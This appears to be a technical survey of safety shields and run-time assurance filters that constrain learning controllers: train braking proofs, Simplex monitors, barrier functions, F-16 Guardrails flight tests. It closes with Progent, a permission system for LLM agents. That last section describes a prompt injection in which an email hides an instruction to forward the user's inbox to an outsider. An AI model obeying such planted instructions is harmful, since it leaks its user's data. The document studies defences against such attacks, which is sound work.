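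Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is *sound* and *optimal* for the robust MDP. Soundness means that every behaviour policy that complies with the shield has a risk of at most p, whichever probabilities in the ranges are the true ones. Optimality means that for every safe policy, there is a compliant one that earns at least as much reward. If the program only approximates the worst-case risks, the compliant policy may earn slightly less. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the shield is also sound in the real environment. At a 95% confidence level, there is up to a 5% chance that some range is wrong and the guarantee doesn't hold. The remaining loss of reward shrinks as more data narrows the ranges.

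The safety proof requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety and at least one policy that can meet the limit even in the worst case. An event that never occurred in the samples may still be possible, so engineers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

When the shield uses a simplified model, optimality also requires that the history of the simplified model determine the history of the full environment. For example, a shield for the game *Pac-Man* can ignore the coins, because Pac-Man's path determines which coins are left. In one of the video-streaming tests, however, the shield ignores a buffer whose level changes at random, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply, although the safety guarantee still holds.

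The experiments covered two versions each of video streaming, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*. The program collected up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action and built the ranges at 95% confidence. The robust shields met the required safety level in every environment where the program could build them. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level with small or moderate samples. With too little data, as in a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the ranges were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more data, the rewards came close to those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to check a risk limit of 5% closely, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorem.

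This method needs a lot of data. At 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, a grid with 225 states and five actions requires 22.5 million samples. The samples have to include dangerous actions, so in practice they come from a simulator, and the guarantee is only as good as the simulator. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by learning from the agent's own experience, but a cautious shield can block actions whose safety is still unknown. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it chooses an action at random. When these random choices also had to obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. However, the shield does not limit the agent's risk when the agent ignores it.

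### Why few people use shields

Even when the model is known exactly, its size is a problem. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, point out that the computation needed to assess every risk in advance grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the states and actions. They instead calculate risks during operation, and only for states that the agent could reach soon. For example, a service robot that has entered a corridor can work out which turns will be safe before it reaches the end. They demonstrated this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. However, the shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss risks that build up slowly.

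Pranger and Könighofer give two practical reasons why reinforcement learning researchers rarely use shields. First, the only tool Pranger and Könighofer know of for building shields in probabilistic environments is their own program, Tempest, which runs from the command line, while most of these researchers work in Python. Users had to read Tempest's output and connect it to their training program themselves. Second, somebody has to model the environment in a specialised language, such as that of the model checker PRISM, leaving out irrelevant details but keeping everything that matters for safety. Many of these researchers have never learned to do this.

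Their Python library, TempestPy, largely removes the software barrier to using shields. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit, and the library builds the shield and connects it to the training program. They also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with automatically generated PRISM models. In one, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. With shields that had risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 per action, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout. In another, where an adversary patrols the grid, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

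Tempest still lists every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that handle many states at once, and to generate models automatically for some robotics and multi-agent simulators. For any other environment, someone still has to write the model by hand.

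## A train controller whose limits loosen as it gathers measurements

Brorholt and colleagues' shield improves as the agent learns more about its environment, but a program has to rebuild it each time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving safety once, before deployment, for every possible value of the unknown quantities. Such a proof is *parametric*, meaning that it treats a quantity like a train's braking rate as a symbol. As the train runs, measurements tighten the bounds on that quantity, and the shield inserts the latest bounds into a formula that the proof has already justified. This is an expansion because the allowed set grows, but it requires no new proof.

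In the main example, a train must stop before a point *e* on the track. The controller chooses at least every T seconds whether to accelerate or brake. Position and speed vary continuously, so a shield built from a discrete model would have to divide them into steps, which often reduces precision.

### When the train may accelerate

Feng and colleagues write their models in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), which describes systems where a program makes decisions and physical quantities change continuously in between. In the train's model, Ctrl contains the controller's choices, and Plant contains the equations of motion, which run for at most T seconds before the next decision. The safety claim is:

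Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The asterisk means "repeated any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the starting conditions (Init) hold, the train never passes *e*, whichever permitted choices the controller makes.

A train that brakes at rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). As with Fulton and Platzer's car, the invariant is that there is always enough room to stop, and braking preserves it. For a train at position x, this means:

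x + v²/(2b) ≤ e

If the train instead accelerates at rate A for T seconds, it moves forward by vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ e

Suppose v = 20 m/s, A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s. The train covers 20.5 m while accelerating and reaches 21 m/s. If the brakes are guaranteed to slow it at 0.5 m/s², it then needs another 441 m to stop, or 461.5 m in total. If the guaranteed rate is 0.9 m/s², it needs 245 m to stop, or 265.5 m in total. A train 430 m from the limit must therefore brake if the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s², but may accelerate if it is 0.9 m/s².

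### From the proof to a runtime check

The formula for acceleration is the part of the proof that runs on the train. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) systematically derives such checks, called monitors, from a verified model. The safety proof shows that every run of the model is safe. ModelPlex then produces an arithmetic formula that tests whether the model could have produced the step just observed, along with a proof that the formula is correct. As long as the formula is true, the safety proof covers the real run. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware.

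Fulton and Platzer's learning car uses ModelPlex monitors. They also describe an adaptive version, in which the agent starts with a finite list of verified models and may take only actions that are safe under all of them. Whenever an observation contradicts a model, the program deletes that model, so the agent may gain new actions. The guarantee holds only if at least one model on the list is accurate. Feng and colleagues replace the list with a continuous range of possibilities and allow for noise in the observations.

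### Leaving the braking rate open

Suppose the controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ. Here θ is how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant push, for example from a tailwind. Neither is known in advance. The strongest braking command is −B, so the braking rate that the shield can count on is:

b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

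With B = 1 m/s², a lower bound of 0.7 on θ and an upper bound of 0.2 on φ give the braking rate of 0.5 used above. If measurements improve these bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.9. (The full rule also allows for a train that accelerates harder than commanded. The example keeps A fixed to show the effect of the brakes alone.)

New knowledge must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. For the train, tighter bounds can only raise b, which shortens the stopping distance, so a train with enough room before an update still has enough afterwards. Feng and colleagues require a proof of this property for every shield, and their program accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. For example, a train at 20 m/s with 230 m left is safe at b = 0.9, because it needs 222 m to stop. Without that rule, a noisier set of measurements could lower b to 0.8. The train would then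 need 250 m, and even full braking would no longer pass the check.

A shield's designer must also prove that every permitted step preserves the invariant, that the invariant implies safety, that at least one action is always available, and that each formula for computing a bound is correct. Feng and colleagues' compiler generates these proof tasks from the shield's description. None of them involves probabilities, because the framework handles the statistics separately.

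### Safe bounds from noisy measurements

In a harder version of the example, the track's slope is unknown and varies with position. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer explain in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* that real controllers need detailed models of motion to guarantee that a train never overshoots its limit. Feng and colleagues represent the slope's effect as a function f(x) added to the train's acceleration at position x. The shield is given only a maximum F for the value of f and a maximum k for its change per metre.

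Each measurement ωᵢ, taken at position xᵢ, equals f(xᵢ) minus some random noise. Since f can't have changed by more than k per metre since then, f(x) is at most ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| plus the noise. The shield can't observe the noise itself, but if the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it exceeds zσ only with a small probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2. Averaging n independent measurements with equal weights gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

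f(x) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ/√n

More measurements reduce the last term, but they come from farther away, which increases the distance term. The table shows the resulting safety margin, in m/s², for a train that takes one measurement every 20 m, starting at its current position. The noise level of σ = 0.1 m/s² is illustrative, and the values of k come from the paper's experiments.

| Measurements averaged | Irregular track (k = 0.002) | Smooth track (k = 0.00001) |
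|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The train should average as many measurements as it can on the smooth track, but on the irregular track averaging 25 is worse than using one. The bound also goes out of date as the train moves, so the shield raises it by k for every metre travelled until a better bound is available.

### Spending the permitted error

Every bound computed this way may be wrong with probability ε, so the designer sets a total *safety budget*, such as 10⁻⁷, and each update uses part of it. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the total used. This leads to Feng and colleagues' main theorem: if the model is correct and the train starts in a safe state with valid bounds, the probability that it ever violates the safety condition is at most the budget, however long the run. Once the budget is used up, the shield stops learning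 from measurements, but the agent can continue safely under the existing bounds.

When the noise is normally distributed, a much stricter budget increases the noise margin only modestly. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ raises z from 5.2 to 6.0, so the margin grows by about 15%.

The agent must choose measurements by where and when they were taken, without seeing their values. Suppose each of 20 measurements gives a bound with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the agent could pick the most favourable bound, that bound would have about a 64% chance of being wrong. The agent also can't reuse a measurement for a later decision, because a lucky error may already have influenced where the train went, and the train's new position would then carry some information about that error.

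An *inference policy* determines when to average measurements, which ones to include and how much of the budget to use. Engineers can write it by hand, or the agent can learn it together with its behaviour policy. To learn it, the agent trains in many different environments, with a new budget for each episode, and observes its current bounds and remaining budget. A poor inference policy wastes the budget and leaves the agent with fewer allowed actions, but can't invalidate the safety theorem.

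The guarantee then applies to each episode separately. If each of 4,000 episodes is allowed an accident probability of 10⁻⁷, the probability of at least one accident can be as high as 0.04%.

### Four tests in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two train tasks, a robot crossing a river, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield. For a fair comparison, they gave the agents without an adaptive shield similar measurement information, but the fixed shield did not use it to allow more actions. The figures are averages over three training runs.

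| Test | Reward, no shield | Training crashes, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 110.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular | 10.0 | 102.7 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth | 9.5 | 94.3 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 325.7 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 987.0 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Agents with either shield never crashed during or after training. Unshielded agents still crashed after training in every test except the one on irregular tracks.

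In both train tasks, the train starts 1,000 m from a station, moving at 30 m/s. Every second, it accelerates or brakes at 4 m/s², and it has to nearly stop within the last 100 m. It earns 10 points for succeeding and loses 10 for overshooting, with a small penalty for each second it takes.

The first task uses the same hill throughout, a hand-written inference policy and a total budget of 10⁻³. The noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², which has no simple formula for averages, so the program needs a general inequality. With 20 measurements and an error probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a margin of about 39 m/s². Hoeffding's inequality also uses the limits on the noise and gives about 0.35 m/s². Chebyshev's margin is useless because the shield already assumes that the slope adds no more than 3 m/s². The agent that used Chebyshev's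 inequality earned 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield.

In the second train task, the track changes in every episode and the agent learns its own inference policy, with a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. On irregular tracks with accurate sensors, a hand-written policy that used measurements at every step earned 9.6, while one that waited 20 steps earned 8.5. On smooth tracks with noisy sensors, they earned 6.4 and 8.7. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings, slightly less than the better hand-written policy in the first and more than either in the second, so the designer did not need to know which kind of track to expect.

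The robot in the river test has to find a bridge at night. It can measure the bridge's position only within 5 m and with its lamp on, which uses energy. The measurements get more accurate as the robot approaches the river. The agent learned to go to the river, turn on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, the robot could never be certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. Its score of −5.0 equals the penalty for waiting all 50 steps with the lamp off.

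In the aircraft test, another plane will meet the agent's plane in 40 seconds, and the agent must keep a minimum vertical distance. Half of the other planes follow the rules of a collision-avoidance system and don't steer towards the agent. The rest may do anything within their physical limits, so the agent has to make a larger detour. A radio call and an analysis of the other plane's path each provide evidence, and each wrongly identifies a plane as cooperative with probability 10⁻⁴. The maximum allowed is 10⁻⁷, so neither signal is enough alone. If both signals agree, the probability of a mistake falls to 10⁻⁸, provided the two errors are independent. If the same fault could cause both, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the maximum.

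Feng and colleagues also varied the budget. In the aircraft test, raising it from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ increased the average reward from 6.0 to 10.1 without any crashes. On the smooth train tracks, the same change raised the reward from 8.6 to 10.2, but the train crashed 124 times during training. This is consistent with the theorem, since training lasted at least 4,000 episodes and the budget permitted a 10% risk in each.

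The absence of crashes at 10⁻⁷ does little to confirm that level of risk, because a few thousand episodes can't distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand. The simulated trains also obeyed the same kind of equations that the shield assumed, so the tests don't show whether real trains would. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, though the tests do show that the shields leave enough freedom for useful work.

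The shield took up at most about 14% of training time, mostly to compute bounds. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, completed 27 of the 32 proof tasks automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. The designer still has to work out the controller's conditions. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates this step with an algorithm that fills in the blanks in a sketch of the controller.

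### The alternative of Gaussian processes

Other adaptive shields represent the unknown part of the environment with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, such as the possible slopes along a track. Its kernel specifies how closely the values at neighbouring points are related. Feng and colleagues object that the kernel hides the assumptions that their own framework states as explicit limits. They argue that the resulting guarantees are harder to interpret and depend on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally".

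They acknowledge that Gaussian processes are flexible in a different way, because they let an engineer model an effect that varies from place to place without setting a hard limit on how fast it changes. Fulton and Platzer cite experiments in which a method of this type worked on real quadrotor drones.

The objection is convincing for a railway, where surveyors can measure the slope and check k. It is less convincing for gusts of wind, because a hard limit on how suddenly the wind can change may be as difficult to justify as a kernel.

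### When the equations or the noise are wrong

The proof covers every value of θ and φ, but it assumes that the train responds to commands as θu + φ. Suppose the brakes weaken at high speed. Measurements at low speed might give an estimated braking rate of 0.9 m/s² when the true rate at 20 m/s is 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s with 265.5 m left, the shield would let the train accelerate for a second. The train would then need 441 m to stop but have only 245 m, so it would pass the limit at 14 m/s. More measurements at low speed would only tighten the bound around the wrong value.

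The rule that bounds may only tighten is justified if θ and φ stay constant, but if rain makes the rails slippery, the shield keeps using the braking rate it inferred when they were dry. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, 2025) describes a shield that starts with an approximate model and becomes more cautious when the model does not match the system's behaviour. In a test on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, this shield allowed safe learning with little human intervention.

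Errors in the noise model can be just as serious. Averaging reduces random errors but not a constant one. If the sensor always reads 0.2 m/s² too low, the bound from 25 measurements on the smooth track, with its margin of 0.11, will almost certainly be wrong, even though the budgeted risk is one in ten million. Averaging also helps less than the formula predicts if the errors are correlated, for example when vibration affects several measurements in a row.

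A ModelPlex monitor can detect some of these failures by comparing the train's motion with the equations. Feng and colleagues' shield monitors the controller's choices but doesn't check whether the train's motion matches the equations. Even when a monitor detects a mismatch, Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the emergency action is safe requires a known limit on how far reality departs from the model. Without such a limit, they write, "safety guarantees are impossible".

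Engineers can at least measure the mismatch before deployment. Ishii (2026) did this for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. The equations for Autoware's steering contain trigonometric functions that make proofs difficult, so Ishii proved safety for a simpler model with adjustable error margins, then compared the model's assumptions with recorded runs from two simulators. The simulated cars reached their target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. Engineers can use such figures to set the margins in a proof, although roads or manoeuvres that weren't simulated may require wider ones.

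## A safety filter flight-tested on an F-16

The train's shield permits acceleration only while full braking could still stop the train in time. Engineers protect aircraft in a similar way, with *safety filters*, also called *run-time assurance* systems. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as a running example and explains that a filter can supervise a neural network the same way it supervises a human pilot.

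### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS follows the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts. The main controller does the actual job and may be a pilot, a neural network or other unverified software. The backup controller only has to keep the system safe. A monitor passes on the main controller's commands as long as the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup.

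Engineers prove that the backup keeps the system safe if it takes over anywhere in a *recoverable region*, and that the monitor never lets the system leave that region. Neither proof depends on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing either one.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 1.6 m/s², so the rover needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The rover must also keep 0.2 m away from obstacles, plus 0.01 m in case one sticks out between two sensors' lines of sight. The monitor therefore intervenes if the next command would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle at full speed, or less than 0.26 m at half speed.

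Some monitors use a recoverable region that engineers calculated in advance. Others simulate the backup's path during operation, as Auto GCAS does with its pull-up. Simulation works when a system is too complex for engineers to calculate the region, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The shields for learning agents described earlier allow any action that leaves at least one safe way to continue. A Simplex monitor checks only whether the backup controller could continue safely. This is much easier to check, but it blocks some actions that would be safe with a better backup.

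### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch from full acceleration to full braking jolts passengers and wears out machinery. A *control barrier function* lets the filter intervene more gradually. It is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. In every state where h is zero or more, at least one command must satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The filter chooses the command closest to the main controller's command among those that satisfy the inequality.

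Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that moves in a straight line towards an obstacle. Suppose its thrusters can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at distance D a suitable function is h = 2D − v². If the thrusters produce an acceleration u, then dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes:

u ≤ h/(4v) − 1

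These are the limits when the obstacle is 10 metres away:

| Speed (m/s) | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 (full thrust) |
| 3 | 11 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.75 |
| 4.47 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

If the main controller commands full thrust at 4 m/s, this filter brakes at 0.75 m/s² instead. A Simplex monitor would allow full thrust for about another quarter of a second and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function therefore restricts the main controller earlier, but the ride is smoother.

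The distance D would not work as h on its own. The thrusters change the distance only by first changing the speed, so the inequality would contain no command for the filter to adjust.

The function must also account for the machine's physical limits. If the spacecraft's h were based on brakes twice as strong as the real ones, the filter would start braking too late. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed filters that keep simulated aircraft away from each other and stop them from crossing a boundary called a *geofence*. The design assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command. Capping commands at the aircraft's limits would lose the formal guarantee, so they tuned the filters to keep commands within reasonable bounds in simulation.

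### Fourteen tests on the X-62 VISTA

Finding a barrier function for a jet with limited controls is difficult. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute one from a backup manoeuvre during the flight instead of writing it down beforehand. They tested their filter, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software.

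The backup is a level turn of 180 degrees, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Guardrails simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way, which serves as h. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the filter starts to intervene. Suppose the pilot rolls towards the geofence at 20 degrees per second and the backup rolls away from it at the same rate. At λ = 0.05, the aircraft still rolls towards the geofence at 18 degrees per second. At λ = 0.5 it doesn't roll at all, and at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 16 degrees per second.

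Blending also needs less computation than searching for the closest safe command, which matters because the model of the aircraft has eight variables. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blended commands keep the aircraft in the safe region, provided the model is correct and the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely after its manoeuvre.

Guardrails enforced limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the pilot), separately and together. The load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The US Air Force Test Pilot School made five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, and Guardrails passed all 14 test points.

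In many of the tests, the pilot tried to break the limits. In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary until Guardrails banked the jet and flew it parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll across, but failed. In a later test, while turning hard towards the geofence with the nose down, the pilot reached the altitude floor and pulled up sharply. Guardrails allowed the climb but limited the command to 4 g.

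The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited only the command, on the assumption that the aircraft would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but it overshot slightly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the command or using a more detailed model of the aircraft's response.

A human pilot gave all the commands, so these flights tested the filter but not a learning controller. The theorem also covers commands from software, as long as they don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. But a learning controller could try combinations of commands that no test pilot would think of, and expose errors in the model that didn't show up in these flights.

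AI agents have flown the same aircraft in other programmes. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 such test flights in December 2022. In tests in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to direct the jet to intercept another aircraft, according to Chase Kohler of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing. Aerospace Testing International reported that a parallel programme added an outside company's autonomous agent and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

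### Returning control after an override

Guardrails returns control gradually as the aircraft moves away from the limit, whereas a Simplex monitor needs a rule for switching back. In the original architecture, the main controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. An *unlatched* monitor switches back as soon as the danger has passed, which can make control jump back and forth. A *latched* monitor waits for a separate condition. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

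Phan and colleagues' monitor returns control of the rover to the main controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, twice the distance at which the monitor takes over when the rover is at full speed. This rules out another override for the next four steps. In a test on an artificial pancreas, the monitor simulates what the main controller would do over the next ten steps and switches back only if no step would trigger an override.

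The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the backup drives the rover, because an unchanged controller may repeat its mistake. During this time the network runs in *shadow mode*: it proposes a command at each step, but the rover doesn't carry it out. A program simulates the result and uses it for training, with a large penalty if the command would have triggered an override.

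The rover made 10,000 simulated trips, and 456 of them included an override. The backup was in control for about 71,000 steps in total, and the program updated the network at each one. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup on 1,000 trips:

| Updates to the network | Trips that would have needed an override | Trips that ran out of time | Trips that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
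| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training. Retraining has the advantage of concentrating on situations the rover actually gets into. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement could be smaller on new terrain.

These experiments also bear on what an agent should learn when a shield replaces its action, a question Alshiekh and colleagues left to the designer. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a pole. A network trained on the backup's replacement actions chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while a network penalised for its own unsafe proposals chose one in none of them. The networks trained on replacement actions had never learned which actions to avoid,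 because the filter had always removed them.

The artificial pancreas gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the backup can only turn off the pump, and the monitor has to predict the effect of each dose well in advance. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which needed an override in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

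*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines this retraining with an automatic method for deriving the switching rule. In simulations of a small power grid, the monitor switched to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, and retraining prevented the network from causing further violations.

### A backup that nobody has verified

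The Simplex proof requires a verified backup controller, which for a complicated system may be as hard to build as a verified main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation.

At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a sequence of commands that should leave the system permanently safe. A car's sequence might end with it parked at the side of the road. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

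The monitor therefore always holds a sequence that is safe from the current state, and this invariant proves the system safe even if both controllers are faulty. The proof requires a correct monitor and a safe initial sequence. It doesn't guarantee that the system gets anything done. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the main controller stays in control if its commands always leave a safe sequence available, the backup always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

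They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two jets pass within 175 feet. With the monitor, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely with the monitor, coming no closer than 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone made long detours and kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart. The monitor let them pass at 1,600 feet, so the aircraft had more freedom as well as a guarantee.

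The drawback is the computation needed at each step. On a laptop, Mehmood and colleagues simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time. Because the controllers make a new decision every two seconds, the laptop would have time to check only about seven seconds of flight before each decision.

### What the filter has to know

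The model behind the Guardrails proof treats the F-16 as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing, with no wind. It also leaves out changes in speed, but in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues propose limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a bounded disturbance to the model, as with Fulton and Platzer's car. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots, and the check took only about 2 milliseconds.

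The filter must also know the system's current state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe it completely, and acknowledge that reconstructing missing information from past observations can introduce errors. If the rover's sensors overestimate the distance to an obstacle by 0.1 m, the monitor intervenes 0.1 m too late and the rover stops about 0.1 m from the obstacle instead of 0.2 m. A filter with bad data can even cause an accident. Auto GCAS could roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground if the navigation system failed, so it doesn't activate when it detects a fault in a system it depends on.

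*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists the loss of GPS or other sensors among the hazards of a planned flight test of a neural network. The test would have two more layers of protection. The test aircraft, either the VISTA or a modified Learjet, switches off experimental software when it exceeds preset limits, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

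Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a cautious backup restricts the main controller. If the rover's backup braked half as hard, it would need 0.4 m to stop from full speed, and the monitor would intervene at 0.61 m instead of 0.41 m. The rover could then no longer drive at full speed through gaps that were safe before. On the F-16, Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. A more aggressive backup would give the pilot more room but intervene more roughly. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed slightly. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but preferred to leave the pilot some authority.

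An overly cautious filter can also be less safe, because people may switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, according to the tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues. In 1995, test pilots flew at the ground to establish when a pilot would normally pull up, and the designers used the results to make the system wait until about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. Pilots can also give up some protection for more freedom to fly low by choosing a mode with smaller safety margins.

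## Progent: permissions that widen only with approval

The limits that Guardrails enforces stay the same for a whole flight. An office agent needs different permissions for every task, and it may not find out which ones until partway through. Such agents act through *tools*, which are functions for jobs like searching emails or sending money. The language model writes a *tool call*, which contains a tool's name and its arguments (such as the recipient of an email). A program carries out the call, and the model reads the result and chooses its next call.

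The result may show that the agent needs another tool. It may also contain a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. If the permission policy never widens, the agent can't finish some legitimate tasks, but if it widens whenever the agent reads that it needs more access, an attacker can widen it too.

To address this conflict, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the permission policy and propose changes to it, while an SMT solver determines whether each change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues added this check on changes in a later revision.

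### A to-do list and a hidden instruction

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The agent can't know what the tasks are until it has read the email. A language model called the *updater* writes the first policy, P1, from the user's request alone, so no attacker has had a chance to influence it. After each step, the updater may propose a new policy based on what the agent has just read.

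| Step | Policy in force | What the agent tries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1: search for this one email | Search for the email | Allowed. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack (a workplace chat service) |
| 2 | P2: also read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | Look up the user's Slack name | Allowed. The name is "alice" |
| 3 | P3: as P2, but send Slack messages only to "alice" | Read the 20 latest emails | Allowed. One contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider |
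| 4 | P4: same as P3 | Email the inbox to the outsider | Blocked |
| 5 | P5: same as P4 | Post the summary to "alice" | Allowed |

The change from P1 to P2 expands the agent's permissions, so it takes effect only after approval, while the change from P2 to P3 narrows them and takes effect at once. After step 3, the updater may recognise the injection and propose nothing. If the injection succeeds, the updater proposes a rule that allows the outgoing email, but the solver classifies this as an expansion and the approver can refuse it, in which case the agent finishes the task without leaking the inbox.

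P2 allows Slack messages to anyone because nobody knows the user's Slack name yet. In this example, the permission lasts for one step and the agent hasn't read the inbox, so it has little to leak. The approver's decision would be harder in a task where the agent already held confidential material when it needed such a broad permission.

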